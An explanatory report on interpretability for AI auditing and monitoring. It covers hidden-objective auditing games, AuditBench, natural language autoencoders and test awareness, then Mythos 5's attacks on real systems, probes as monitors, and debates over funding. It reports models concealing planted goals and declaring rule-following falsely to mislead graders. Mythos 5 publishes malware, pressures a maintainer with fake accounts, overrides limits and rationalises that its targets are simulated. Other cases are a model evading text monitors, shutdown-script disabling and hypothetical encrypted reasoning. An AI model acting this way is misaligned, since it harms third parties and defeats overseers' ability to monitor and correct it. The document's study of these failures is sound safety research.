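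Four teams tried to find a hidden objective that had been trained into a language model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and ordinary questioning. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed. The result doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed, because every team with the weights could also search the training data.

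Later experiments suggest that the SAE's training data was crucial. Trenton Bricken and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one trained on text that lacked the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the first SAE may have worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. If so, it would be much less useful for finding a flaw that no document describes.

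### AuditBench

One planted flaw can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore planted 14 behaviours in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and a habit of inventing citations. They planted each behaviour using either transcripts that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either ordinary fine-tuning or KTO, a preference method that also penalises confessions. These combinations produced 56 models.

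The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in batches | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, in batches | 53.2% |
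| Continuing a given opening, in batches | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools make the model produce text outside its usual role as an assistant, without examining its internals. This text may reveal information that its usual answers would conceal. A second model writes a varied batch of prompts for these tools. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than chat.

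Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five internal tools: an SAE, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. On average, the tools helped only with the models that were easiest to audit.

| How the behaviour got into the model | Training against confession | Average change with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
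| Documents | Fine-tuning | +6.7 points |
| Transcripts | Fine-tuning | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

The averages hide some clear successes. In one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE, which had picked out features for AI governance and criticism of government. The agent found it in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the batch tools, so the internal tools were not the only ones that helped. None of these tools helped with a model that gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise.

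Agents often failed to use relevant evidence that a tool had produced. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering models towards honesty hindered the agents, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agents wasted time on them.

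A more capable investigator might make better use of the same evidence. The benchmark is also generous in some respects. It allows ten guesses, and Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces inside a model than a flaw that developed gradually. But black-box methods don't always do better. The same researchers cite a 2025 game in which prompts and answers alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

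How a flaw was put into a model can affect an audit as much as the auditor's tools do. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested an auditing agent on models with planted biases in clinical settings. The agent had 15 turns, and each use of an internal tool used up two turns. Without internal tools, agents succeeded more often on models that stated their bias more often (correlation 0.79). The pattern was similar with them.

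### Natural language autoencoders

Tools that examine a model's internals usually return feature lists or scores that someone has to interpret. The Jacobian lens gives words, but only one at a time. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a few paragraphs about an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into text, and the other, the reconstructor, turns that text back into an activation.

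1. Take an activation h from a middle or late layer and insert it into the verbaliser's prompt in place of a word.
2. Let the verbaliser write an explanation.
3. Give the reconstructor only that explanation and let it produce an activation, h′.
4. Calculate the error, which is the squared distance between h and h′. Train the reconstructor to reduce it, and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for explanations that lead to a small error.

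The researchers measure quality as the share of variance explained:

share explained = 1 − average error / average error from always guessing the mean activation

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.50 and the autoencoder reduces it to 0.15, the share explained is 0.7. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable text, so the two networks could learn to encode information in text that people can't understand, and some early runs did produce garbled text. To avoid this, the researchers first trained both networks on summaries of ordinary passages written by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked it to imagine what a language model would be thinking at the end of each passage. This kept the explanations readable, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it also introduced unknown biases.

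Several checks suggest that the explanations carry real information. Paraphrasing them or translating them into French barely reduced the quality of the reconstruction, which is evidence against a private code. The explanations also mostly agreed with the active SAE features. In a stronger check, the researchers edited an explanation and observed the effect on the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

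That result could mean only that the vector promotes the word "mouse". In another test, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did. Neither word names a number, so the explanation apparently captured something the model used to choose its answer. But the behaviour was fragile and didn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

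### When an explanation invents things

The main objection to NLAs is that their explanations contain made-up details. For the poem about the rabbit, one explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of such false claims, which more training didn't reduce.

Explanations were more likely to be right about a passage's general subject, such as Korean royal history, than about details such as a particular king or book. True claims also tended to recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough to show whether any single claim was true.

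All of these checks compare an explanation with the text the model had read. Auditors mostly care about claims that can't be checked this way, such as that the model suspects a trick. The verbaliser is a complete language model, so it could infer what a model in that position would probably be thinking and write that down, which a probe or an SAE is too simple to do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use NLAs to suggest explanations and look for independent evidence before accepting them.

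Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test of NLAs on the 2025 auditing game, with an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the hidden aim in 12 to 15 per cent of runs. Agents without an NLA found it in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA had not been trained on the invented documents, but it started as a copy of the model that had, so it could draw on what that model had learned.

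This is the best evidence so far that an internal tool can reveal a planted motive without the help of training data, but the audits still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. The result also depended on the layer. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model described individual habits but not the aim behind them. When the agents could search only the first-stage training text, which contained the fictional study, they did well without an NLA, and adding one did not improve their results.

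### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Transformer's news article *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 4.5 far better than earlier models at recognising tests. Before releasing the model in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal representations linked to this ability and repeated some of their safety tests. The model's system card reports that misbehaviour became more common in some of those tests, so at least part of the good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test.

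Such an experiment needs a control because steering has side effects. Random directions are a lenient control, since they changed almost nothing in Ong and colleagues' measurements. Suppressing meaningful but unrelated directions would be stricter.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure unspoken suspicion with an NLA. They used it to explain 50 random tokens from each response, and counted a response as showing suspicion if any explanation referred to a test. This rule can overstate suspicion, because if one explanation in a thousand were wrongly flagged, about 5 per cent of responses would be wrongly counted. The results therefore have to be compared with ordinary use. Anthropic reports signs of suspicion on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16 per cent of runs of a test for destructive actions, but in less than 1 per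 cent of real conversations on claude.ai. In the destructive-action test, the model never voiced any suspicion.

Nobody can observe the model's test awareness, so the researchers checked the NLA measure by changing things that should affect that awareness. Steering towards or away from test awareness moved the measure in the expected direction in all six tests they tried. Rewriting prompts to sound more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged. The measure is therefore useful for comparing tests, but it doesn't give the true rate of test awareness. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the NLA registered suspicion less often than the model's output openly stated it.

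Interpretability tools have also suggested motives for behaviour that was already visible. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, but it used one anyway and added a line declaring that it hadn't. The NLA explanations described the line as a way to mislead a grader. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by a policy institute, adds that Anthropic's tools found features related to concealment while the model was breaking rules. Anyone who read the code could have caught the false declaration, but the tools added evidence that it was deliberate.

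### Anthropic's security incidents

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the four most serious field cases so far. Claude models doing hacking exercises had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and they broke into real systems. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe.

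In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Whether the model believed this matters because a mistake and a pretence call for different remedies. Most of what Anthropic learned came from the model's behaviour. When researchers showed the evidence piece by piece to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged this for only about 1 per cent. Stronger signs that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge the possibility but didn't significantly change its actions. It abandoned its original plan only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet.

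The investigators then looked for unspoken doubts using an NLA and the T-lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

| Evidence from Mythos 5's activations | Result |
|---|---|
| Words of doubt in the T-lens while the model described a simulation | 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in comparison text |
| "This is real" in NLA explanations of such statements | 44 of 234 actions (19%) |
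| Repeated signs of rationalising in NLA explanations of its answers to questions | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) |

Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive on its own and says it only weakly suggests that the model's statements didn't match its internal state. Each result has an innocent reading. An NLA explanation such as "building a justification for continuing" may just describe the text, because the model was writing an argument for continuing. An explanation that mentions a real payment page may reflect what was on the page, not a belief about it.

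A second incident had a better comparison. An internal research model often stated that it wouldn't attack real targets and then carried on, usually by arguing that the targets were simulated. The NLA's output contained repeated signs of rationalising for 10 of 210 such answers, and for none where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. We would expect this difference if the NLA were detecting real rationalising, but the signal is so rare that a small comparison group could easily contain none by chance.

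The researchers could count how often an NLA led to the right answer in the auditing game, but no such score is possible here. Anthropic trusted the models' written reasoning and answers to questions more than the tools that examine the models' internals.

### The UK AI Security Institute case

In another incident, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers during a hacking test on 28 July 2026 (AISI, *Incident Report*). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, though AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

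In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Researchers can find this contradiction by comparing the model's actions with its answers, without reading its activations. Internal evidence would be most useful for determining whether the model had the harm in mind while it was attacking, but the tools gave only weak hints about this in Anthropic's own incidents.

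### Probes as monitors

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it explains, which makes it too expensive for constant monitoring. A linear probe needs only a weighted sum:

score = w · h + b

Here h is an activation, and w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples. A developer can calculate the score for every token and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold.

Probes do well when researchers know what to look for and have examples of it, as in Google DeepMind's tests on harmful intent. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found that simple probes could predict, almost without error, when models with planted backdoors were about to misbehave. But planted backdoors may be unusually easy to detect, and the same probes might not detect a deceptive aim that arose in ordinary training.

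Anthropic has tested probe classifiers on real misbehaviour from the 2026 incidents. It took the hacking classifiers that help safeguard its released models and ran them on the actions in the first three incidents. Each classifier flagged more than 40 per cent of the turns in every transcript, including many from before the model reached the public internet. One flag is enough to end a session, so these safeguards would have stopped all three attacks.

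But the probes detected hacking, which was the assigned task. They didn't detect that the model had moved from a permitted target to a real one. Anthropic leaves the safeguards off during security tests because they would raise too many alarms. False alarms add up in long sessions. If a probe wrongly flagged one harmless turn in a thousand, a session of 500 turns would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

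Monitors that read the model's text have a different weakness. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A probe doesn't process the reasoning in the same way and might be harder to mislead, but the hacking probes don't show whether this is true, because they didn't have to distinguish real targets from simulated ones.

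### From a symptom to a cause and a repair

The clearest case of internal evidence leading to a cause comes from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The fault was obvious without any tool, but NLA explanations showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it began to answer, and before any plausible clue in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Retraining without them would be a stronger test, but the guess was specific and the data matched it.

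In another case, a faulty calculator returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491, and the same model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. This explains one answer in some detail, but not why training produced a model that would omit the conflict.

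The security incidents are less well explained. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of its biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Milder versions of this reasoning appeared in roughly 2 to 4 per cent of training episodes for recent models, but they didn't become more common as training went on. Adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced the bias in a separate test.

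Newer models behaved better in a simulated version of the exercises. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic attributes part of the improvement to changes in its training environments. It made those changes before the investigation, when it was not tracking biased reasoning closely, so they didn't depend on finding the parts of the model responsible.

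## Funding, research priorities and the arguments behind them

Much of the internal evidence about Mythos 5 came from Anthropic's own interpretability team. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI don't publish what their interpretability work costs, so there is no reliable total for global spending on interpretability. The public figures can't simply be added up, because some are investments in a company and others are grants that also fund other kinds of research.

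### Company money

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "doubling down" on interpretability and investing in startups that work on it, but gave no amounts. He also expected a commercial return, because some customers need to explain a model's decisions, as mortgage lenders may be legally required to do. The few public headcounts are small. Google DeepMind's researchers counted five people in Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic in late 2025, though that was only part of Anthropic's interpretability staff. Besides salaries, labs have to pay for computing power, and training a large transcoder takes a lot of it.

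Goodfire, the company behind the survey of Qwen neurons, is the clearest case of private investment. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025, and its valuation had reached $1.25 billion by February 2026. These figures don't show how much it spends on research, because a company can spread $50 million over several years and spend part of it on sales, and a valuation reflects what investors expect the company to earn.

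OpenAI's interest suggests that Goodfire's price has risen since its February valuation. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times. A price of $5 billion would be four times the February valuation. OpenAI staff were trying to work out how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI that summer. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, also from The Information, reports that Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work on neurons.

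On 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four outside organisations that will work on its premises to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring: Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. The arrangement lets Goodfire work closely with a leading laboratory's systems, which outside researchers usually cannot do. It also creates a conflict of interest, because a company that might sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to go easy on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's protocols for the assessments cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

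These dealings show that AI companies want to know why their models misbehave and will consider paying a great deal to find out. They are weak evidence that interpretability methods work, because OpenAI was looking for help after a crisis and may have valued Goodfire's staff as much as its tools.

### Grants and government programmes

Public and charitable funders disclose amounts more often, but usually for AI safety as a whole. In February 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research, several of them in interpretability, and planned to spend about $40 million. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for a range of fields, including interpretability. Neither figure shows how much interpretability received.

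In 2024 the US National Science Foundation awarded $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Northeastern University that lets academics run experiments on the internals of large open models. In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which recommended a programme on interpretability, control and robustness under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but did not specify how much funding it should receive.

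Amodei argued that governments should encourage interpretability research but not require companies to use the methods, because they were too immature for legislators to know what to ask for. A law could instead make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Amodei also proposed export controls on chips. If these gave democracies a lead of one or two years over China, Amodei argued, democracies could use part of that lead to improve interpretability before building the most powerful systems. This would require companies to slow down when they are ahead, and export controls alone wouldn't make them do that.

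Nobody publishes a figure for spending on alignment by training either, so it isn't possible to say whether interpretability gets too much or too little by comparison. Companies use preference training to make their products useful as well as safe, so most of its cost would remain even if safety were not a concern. The Alignment Project funds both interpretability and work on training methods, so even its budget is hard to split between the two.

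### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to try to reverse-engineer whole networks. In late 2025 it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved to practical safety problems and would judge its progress on measurable tasks. The team gave several reasons. It was disappointed by the progress on reverse-engineering, both its own and other people's. Models had become capable enough for researchers to study questions that had once been hypothetical. Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now mattered, which involves large models working as agents in complicated environments and reasoning at length.

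The team now chooses a goal that would matter for safety, then a "proxy task" to measure progress towards it. Examples include a blind audit for a planted aim and predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail. They can still explore out of curiosity, but they set a time limit, often two weeks, and then look for a task on which the discovery helps.

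Neel Nanda, who leads the team, began a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that recognised its safety tests. When Anthropic's researchers used steering to suppress that recognition, the measured rate of misbehaviour rose from zero to about 8 per cent. They hadn't needed to find a circuit, and an ordinary steering vector had worked at least as well as features from sparse autoencoders. Nanda's team acknowledges that the vector might have contained something related to misbehaviour, which would have raised the rate by itself, but doubts that it did.

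In another case, the team explained a model's behaviour without examining its internals. While solving mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled the script that would shut it down, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. The team read its reasoning and found confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always allowed it. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

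The team's experience with sparse autoencoders, on which it spent much of 2024, also influenced the decision. It had tracked how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt a model's activations for a given number of active features. Accuracy improved, but nobody could say how much was enough, or for what purpose. The researchers learned more from practical tests, such as the one on harmful intent.

### Anthropic's change of direction

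A year later, on 3 December 2026, Anthropic's team announced a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying how models think at other levels of abstraction.

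One argument for interpretability research is that a model's output may soon reveal less about its reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models write out less of their reasoning, monitors that read text will miss more, and developers will need monitors that read activations.

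Anthropic also has more incidents to investigate and explain to the public, such as its models' attacks on real computer systems. Lindsey argues that these investigations often depend on what the model was thinking when it acted, which is a natural question for interpretability. The team also wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment, rather than explain faults after they appear.

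Google DeepMind's researchers changed their research priorities largely because full understanding had come to seem unachievable. Lindsey puts more weight on the need for somebody to work on urgent problems now. A supporter of the older, more ambitious programme could accept Lindsey's reasons and still think another group should continue it.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's work on sparse transformers, defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), stressing that this was a personal opinion and not necessarily the view of OpenAI's team. Gao argues that understanding a mechanism is most valuable when two explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, a scheming model and an honest one may pass the same tests. Gao compares testing from outside with debugging a program using print statements, each of which reveals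 a little and may mislead, whereas a proper debugger shows the programmer many wrong assumptions at once.

Few people on the practical side would dispute this, but they would question whether the understanding has to be complete. Google DeepMind's team expects partial methods to provide useful evidence about motives. The audits and incident investigations show that this evidence has been limited so far. Nobody knows how to produce a complete account of Mythos 5, though one might have settled whether it really believed its targets were simulated.

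Gao's other main argument is that advanced AI will probably differ a great deal from current models, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning. Someone who knows why it works has a better chance of seeing which changes would break it. Nanda's team agrees that this matters but doubts that anyone can tell in advance which knowledge will carry over to future systems, since much existing interpretability work doesn't carry over. The team expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble today's. testingthewaters expects some of Goodfire's findings about ordinary neurons to apply to the leading laboratories' models, but perhaps only until fully recurrent designs become normal.

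The programme also needs a way to measure its progress. Gao proposes two kinds of test. In one, researchers replace a feature's activations with values predicted from its description and check whether the model still performs well. In the other, they check whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient under the strictest available ablations. Every existing technique scores zero on the strongest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and gradually make them harder. Gao sees these scores as room for improvement, but a funder could equally take them as a sign of how far the field is from its goal.

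As evidence of progress, Gao compares two circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The 2022 indirect object circuit had over 1,500 channels, counting 64 for each attention head. The newer circuits in sparse models need about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the newer work because the researchers trained those models to be easy to interpret. Gao acknowledges this but thinks the methods can probably be extended to existing models. The next goal would be a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's first language model, from which researchers might learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

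### Amodei's timetable

In his essay, Amodei argues more broadly that if developers could see what a model knows and intends, they might catch deception, block every jailbreak systematically instead of one at a time, and use AI in areas where even rare mistakes are unacceptable. His long-term aim is an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal most of a model's faults and that developers would repeat after each attempt to fix them. He would "bet strongly" on achieving this within 5 to 10 years, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

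The same essay predicts that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, several years before the scan. Amodei treats this as a reason to hurry, but it could also be a reason to fund cheaper methods that will be ready sooner. By 2025, Anthropic had found about 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but it thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. 30 million would be about 3 per cent of that. The 2027 goal also looks difficult now, since Anthropic's pre-release audits missed how severe Mythos 5's misalignment was.

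In *on optimism for interpretability*, Goodfire argues that researchers can build the tools to make frontier AI understandable, and that the open question is whether they can do so before companies widely deploy superintelligent models. Goodfire and Anthropic both have a financial interest in this view, which doesn't make it wrong but is a reason to give their results more weight than their confidence.

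### The case against making it a priority

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that years of work have failed to give insight into how AI behaves because the field rests on the mistaken assumption that researchers can explain a very complex system by working upwards from its smallest parts. Meteorologists don't forecast a storm by following each molecule, and there may be no short description of a huge network in terms of its neurons either. Hendrycks prefers to study larger patterns in a model's activations, which has much in common with probes and steering.

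Interpretability research has led to some improvements in AI models, so the charge that it has produced nothing is too strong. Chris Potts of Stanford University lists examples in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found a better image classifier by using a new method for attributing a network's decisions. The discovery of induction heads later helped researchers design alternatives to the transformer. Most of the examples made models more capable, but none required a complete explanation of a model, so they don't resolve the doubt about full reverse-engineering.

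A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* gives a more careful version of that doubt. If full understanding means that one person can answer any question about a model, it seems impossible, because models absorb more detail about the world than a human mind can hold. It could instead mean that the person can answer one question at a time, given long enough. But to be certain of the answer, they would have to rule out a hidden mechanism elsewhere in the model that changes it, which again requires knowing everything. They might settle for an answer that is well supported but not certain, though self-repair and negative heads make even that difficult in practice. The commenter asks why anyone would still call a programme with this weaker goal ambitious.

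Gao had already conceded that full understanding might be impossible and defended the attempt as a big bet with a big payoff. That payoff justifies the money only if the odds of success are high enough, and nobody has estimated them well. Gao's argument is a better case for keeping some groups on the problem than for making it the field's main activity. The commenter also wants the ambitious work to continue as part of a wider portfolio.

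Nanda's team thinks progress has been slow because networks combine some clear structure, which accounts for the most important influences on behaviour, with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Interpretability has succeeded mostly with the clear structure. A larger sparse autoencoder, for instance, picks up concepts that a smaller one left in its error. The team is willing to leave much of the mess unexplained. This is reasonable for diagnosing a common fault but riskier for ruling out a rare one, because a dangerous behaviour could depend on the unexplained part.

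Another reply to Gao points out that practical methods can push models to evade detectors. In the worst case, a model could encrypt its thoughts so that a monitor couldn't read them. Someone who understood the mechanism could correct the cause instead of training against a detector. This is an advantage if full understanding is achievable, but no one has tested whether detailed circuit explanations remain more reliable than probes under that kind of training pressure.

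### Moving a metric or understanding a model

Some researchers object that measurable tasks encourage people to raise a score without learning anything important. One commenter on Google DeepMind's announcement argues that major scientific advances usually come from open-ended curiosity. The commenter says Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might never have finished them if they had pursued only plans with a foreseeable benefit. On this view, a field full of two-week projects will miss ideas that take years to develop. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from small steps, which can substantially reduce the risks from AI even if they never solve the whole problem.

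Nanda's team accepts part of the objection. They warn that a lie detector might get a perfect score by flagging only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", and miss a model that deceives more carefully. They advise researchers to keep asking how success on the task could differ from success at the real goal. They also admit that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. They claim only that too many interpretability researchers already prefer such work, so the next person to join the field would do more good on a practical problem.

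Researchers with ambitious aims can also end up optimising for a metric, as the work on reconstruction accuracy and circuit faithfulness shows. Gao also describes an incentive problem, in which researchers who use stricter tests may work harder for results that look no more impressive than older ones. Gao proposes that the field give more credit for rigour.

Lindsey's team works between the two approaches. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for checking a final result but not very helpful during the research. The team starts with a puzzling behaviour and tries many tools until it can explain it. This seems a sensible compromise for experienced researchers, who can often tell when a line of work is unproductive. A new team with the same freedom would be more likely to fool itself.

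### Evidence that would justify more or less money

The most useful evidence would come from comparing interpretability with simpler methods on the same problem and with the same budget. Prompting and ordinary probes have often done better in such comparisons so far. If Lindsey is right that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative, the simpler methods should get worse over time and lose their lead. Developers could check this by running the same comparison on each new model. If interpretability tools keep doing worse even as models become harder to monitor from outside, funders should spend less on them as practical tools.

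Average success rates are a poor guide to what an extra tool is worth, because two tools may find the same flaws. Suppose auditors find 60 of 100 planted flaws by talking to a model, and 20 by using an internal tool that costs $100,000. If 15 of those 20 were among the 60, the tool has revealed only five new flaws, at $20,000 each, compared with $5,000 each if all 20 had been new. It might still be good value if those five are the dangerous ones. Funders could make this calculation if auditors published which flaws each tool found, not just how many. In the audits so far, natural language autoencoders have come closest to finding flaws that other methods missed. A larger contribution of this kind, on flaws that nobody had planted, would be a strong reason to spend more.

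The ambitious programme needs a different test, because its supporters don't expect it to outperform other methods on today's tasks. They could commit in advance to predictions that follow from an explanation and that other methods would not suggest. The sparse model's predicted failure on long nested lists is a small example. Predicting that a safety method will fail in a new kind of model, before anyone observes the failure, would be much more impressive. Some researchers propose a standard closer to engineering: a team traces a fault to a mechanism, repairs it, and proves for a limited set of inputs that the repair broke nothing else. Repeated failure on targets this narrow would be a strong argument against spending more on complete explanations.

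AI agents could change the budget more than any of these results could. Amodei expected a model to contain millions of circuits. Gao and colleagues took about a working day to interpret each circuit, so one person working at that speed would need more than 4,000 years to interpret a million. No plausible increase in funding would pay people to do that, but agents could do much of it if the cost of each explanation fell far enough. A commenter who supports Gao gives this as one reason the programme might succeed in time, and thinks current work could be worthwhile as preparation even if its direct results are limited.

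Agents also reduce the labour needed for the competing methods. They can write thousands of test prompts or try out new training data, and when Anthropic let agents choose their own methods, most of the methods they chose relied on training. Automation is therefore a reason to expand interpretability only if it helps interpretability more than it helps the competing methods. It may help a lot, since labelling neurons and tracing circuits are slow and repetitive. But an agent can also produce large numbers of plausible explanations that nobody has checked, so funding for interpretability might do the most good if it went to tests that can tell the right explanations from the wrong ones.
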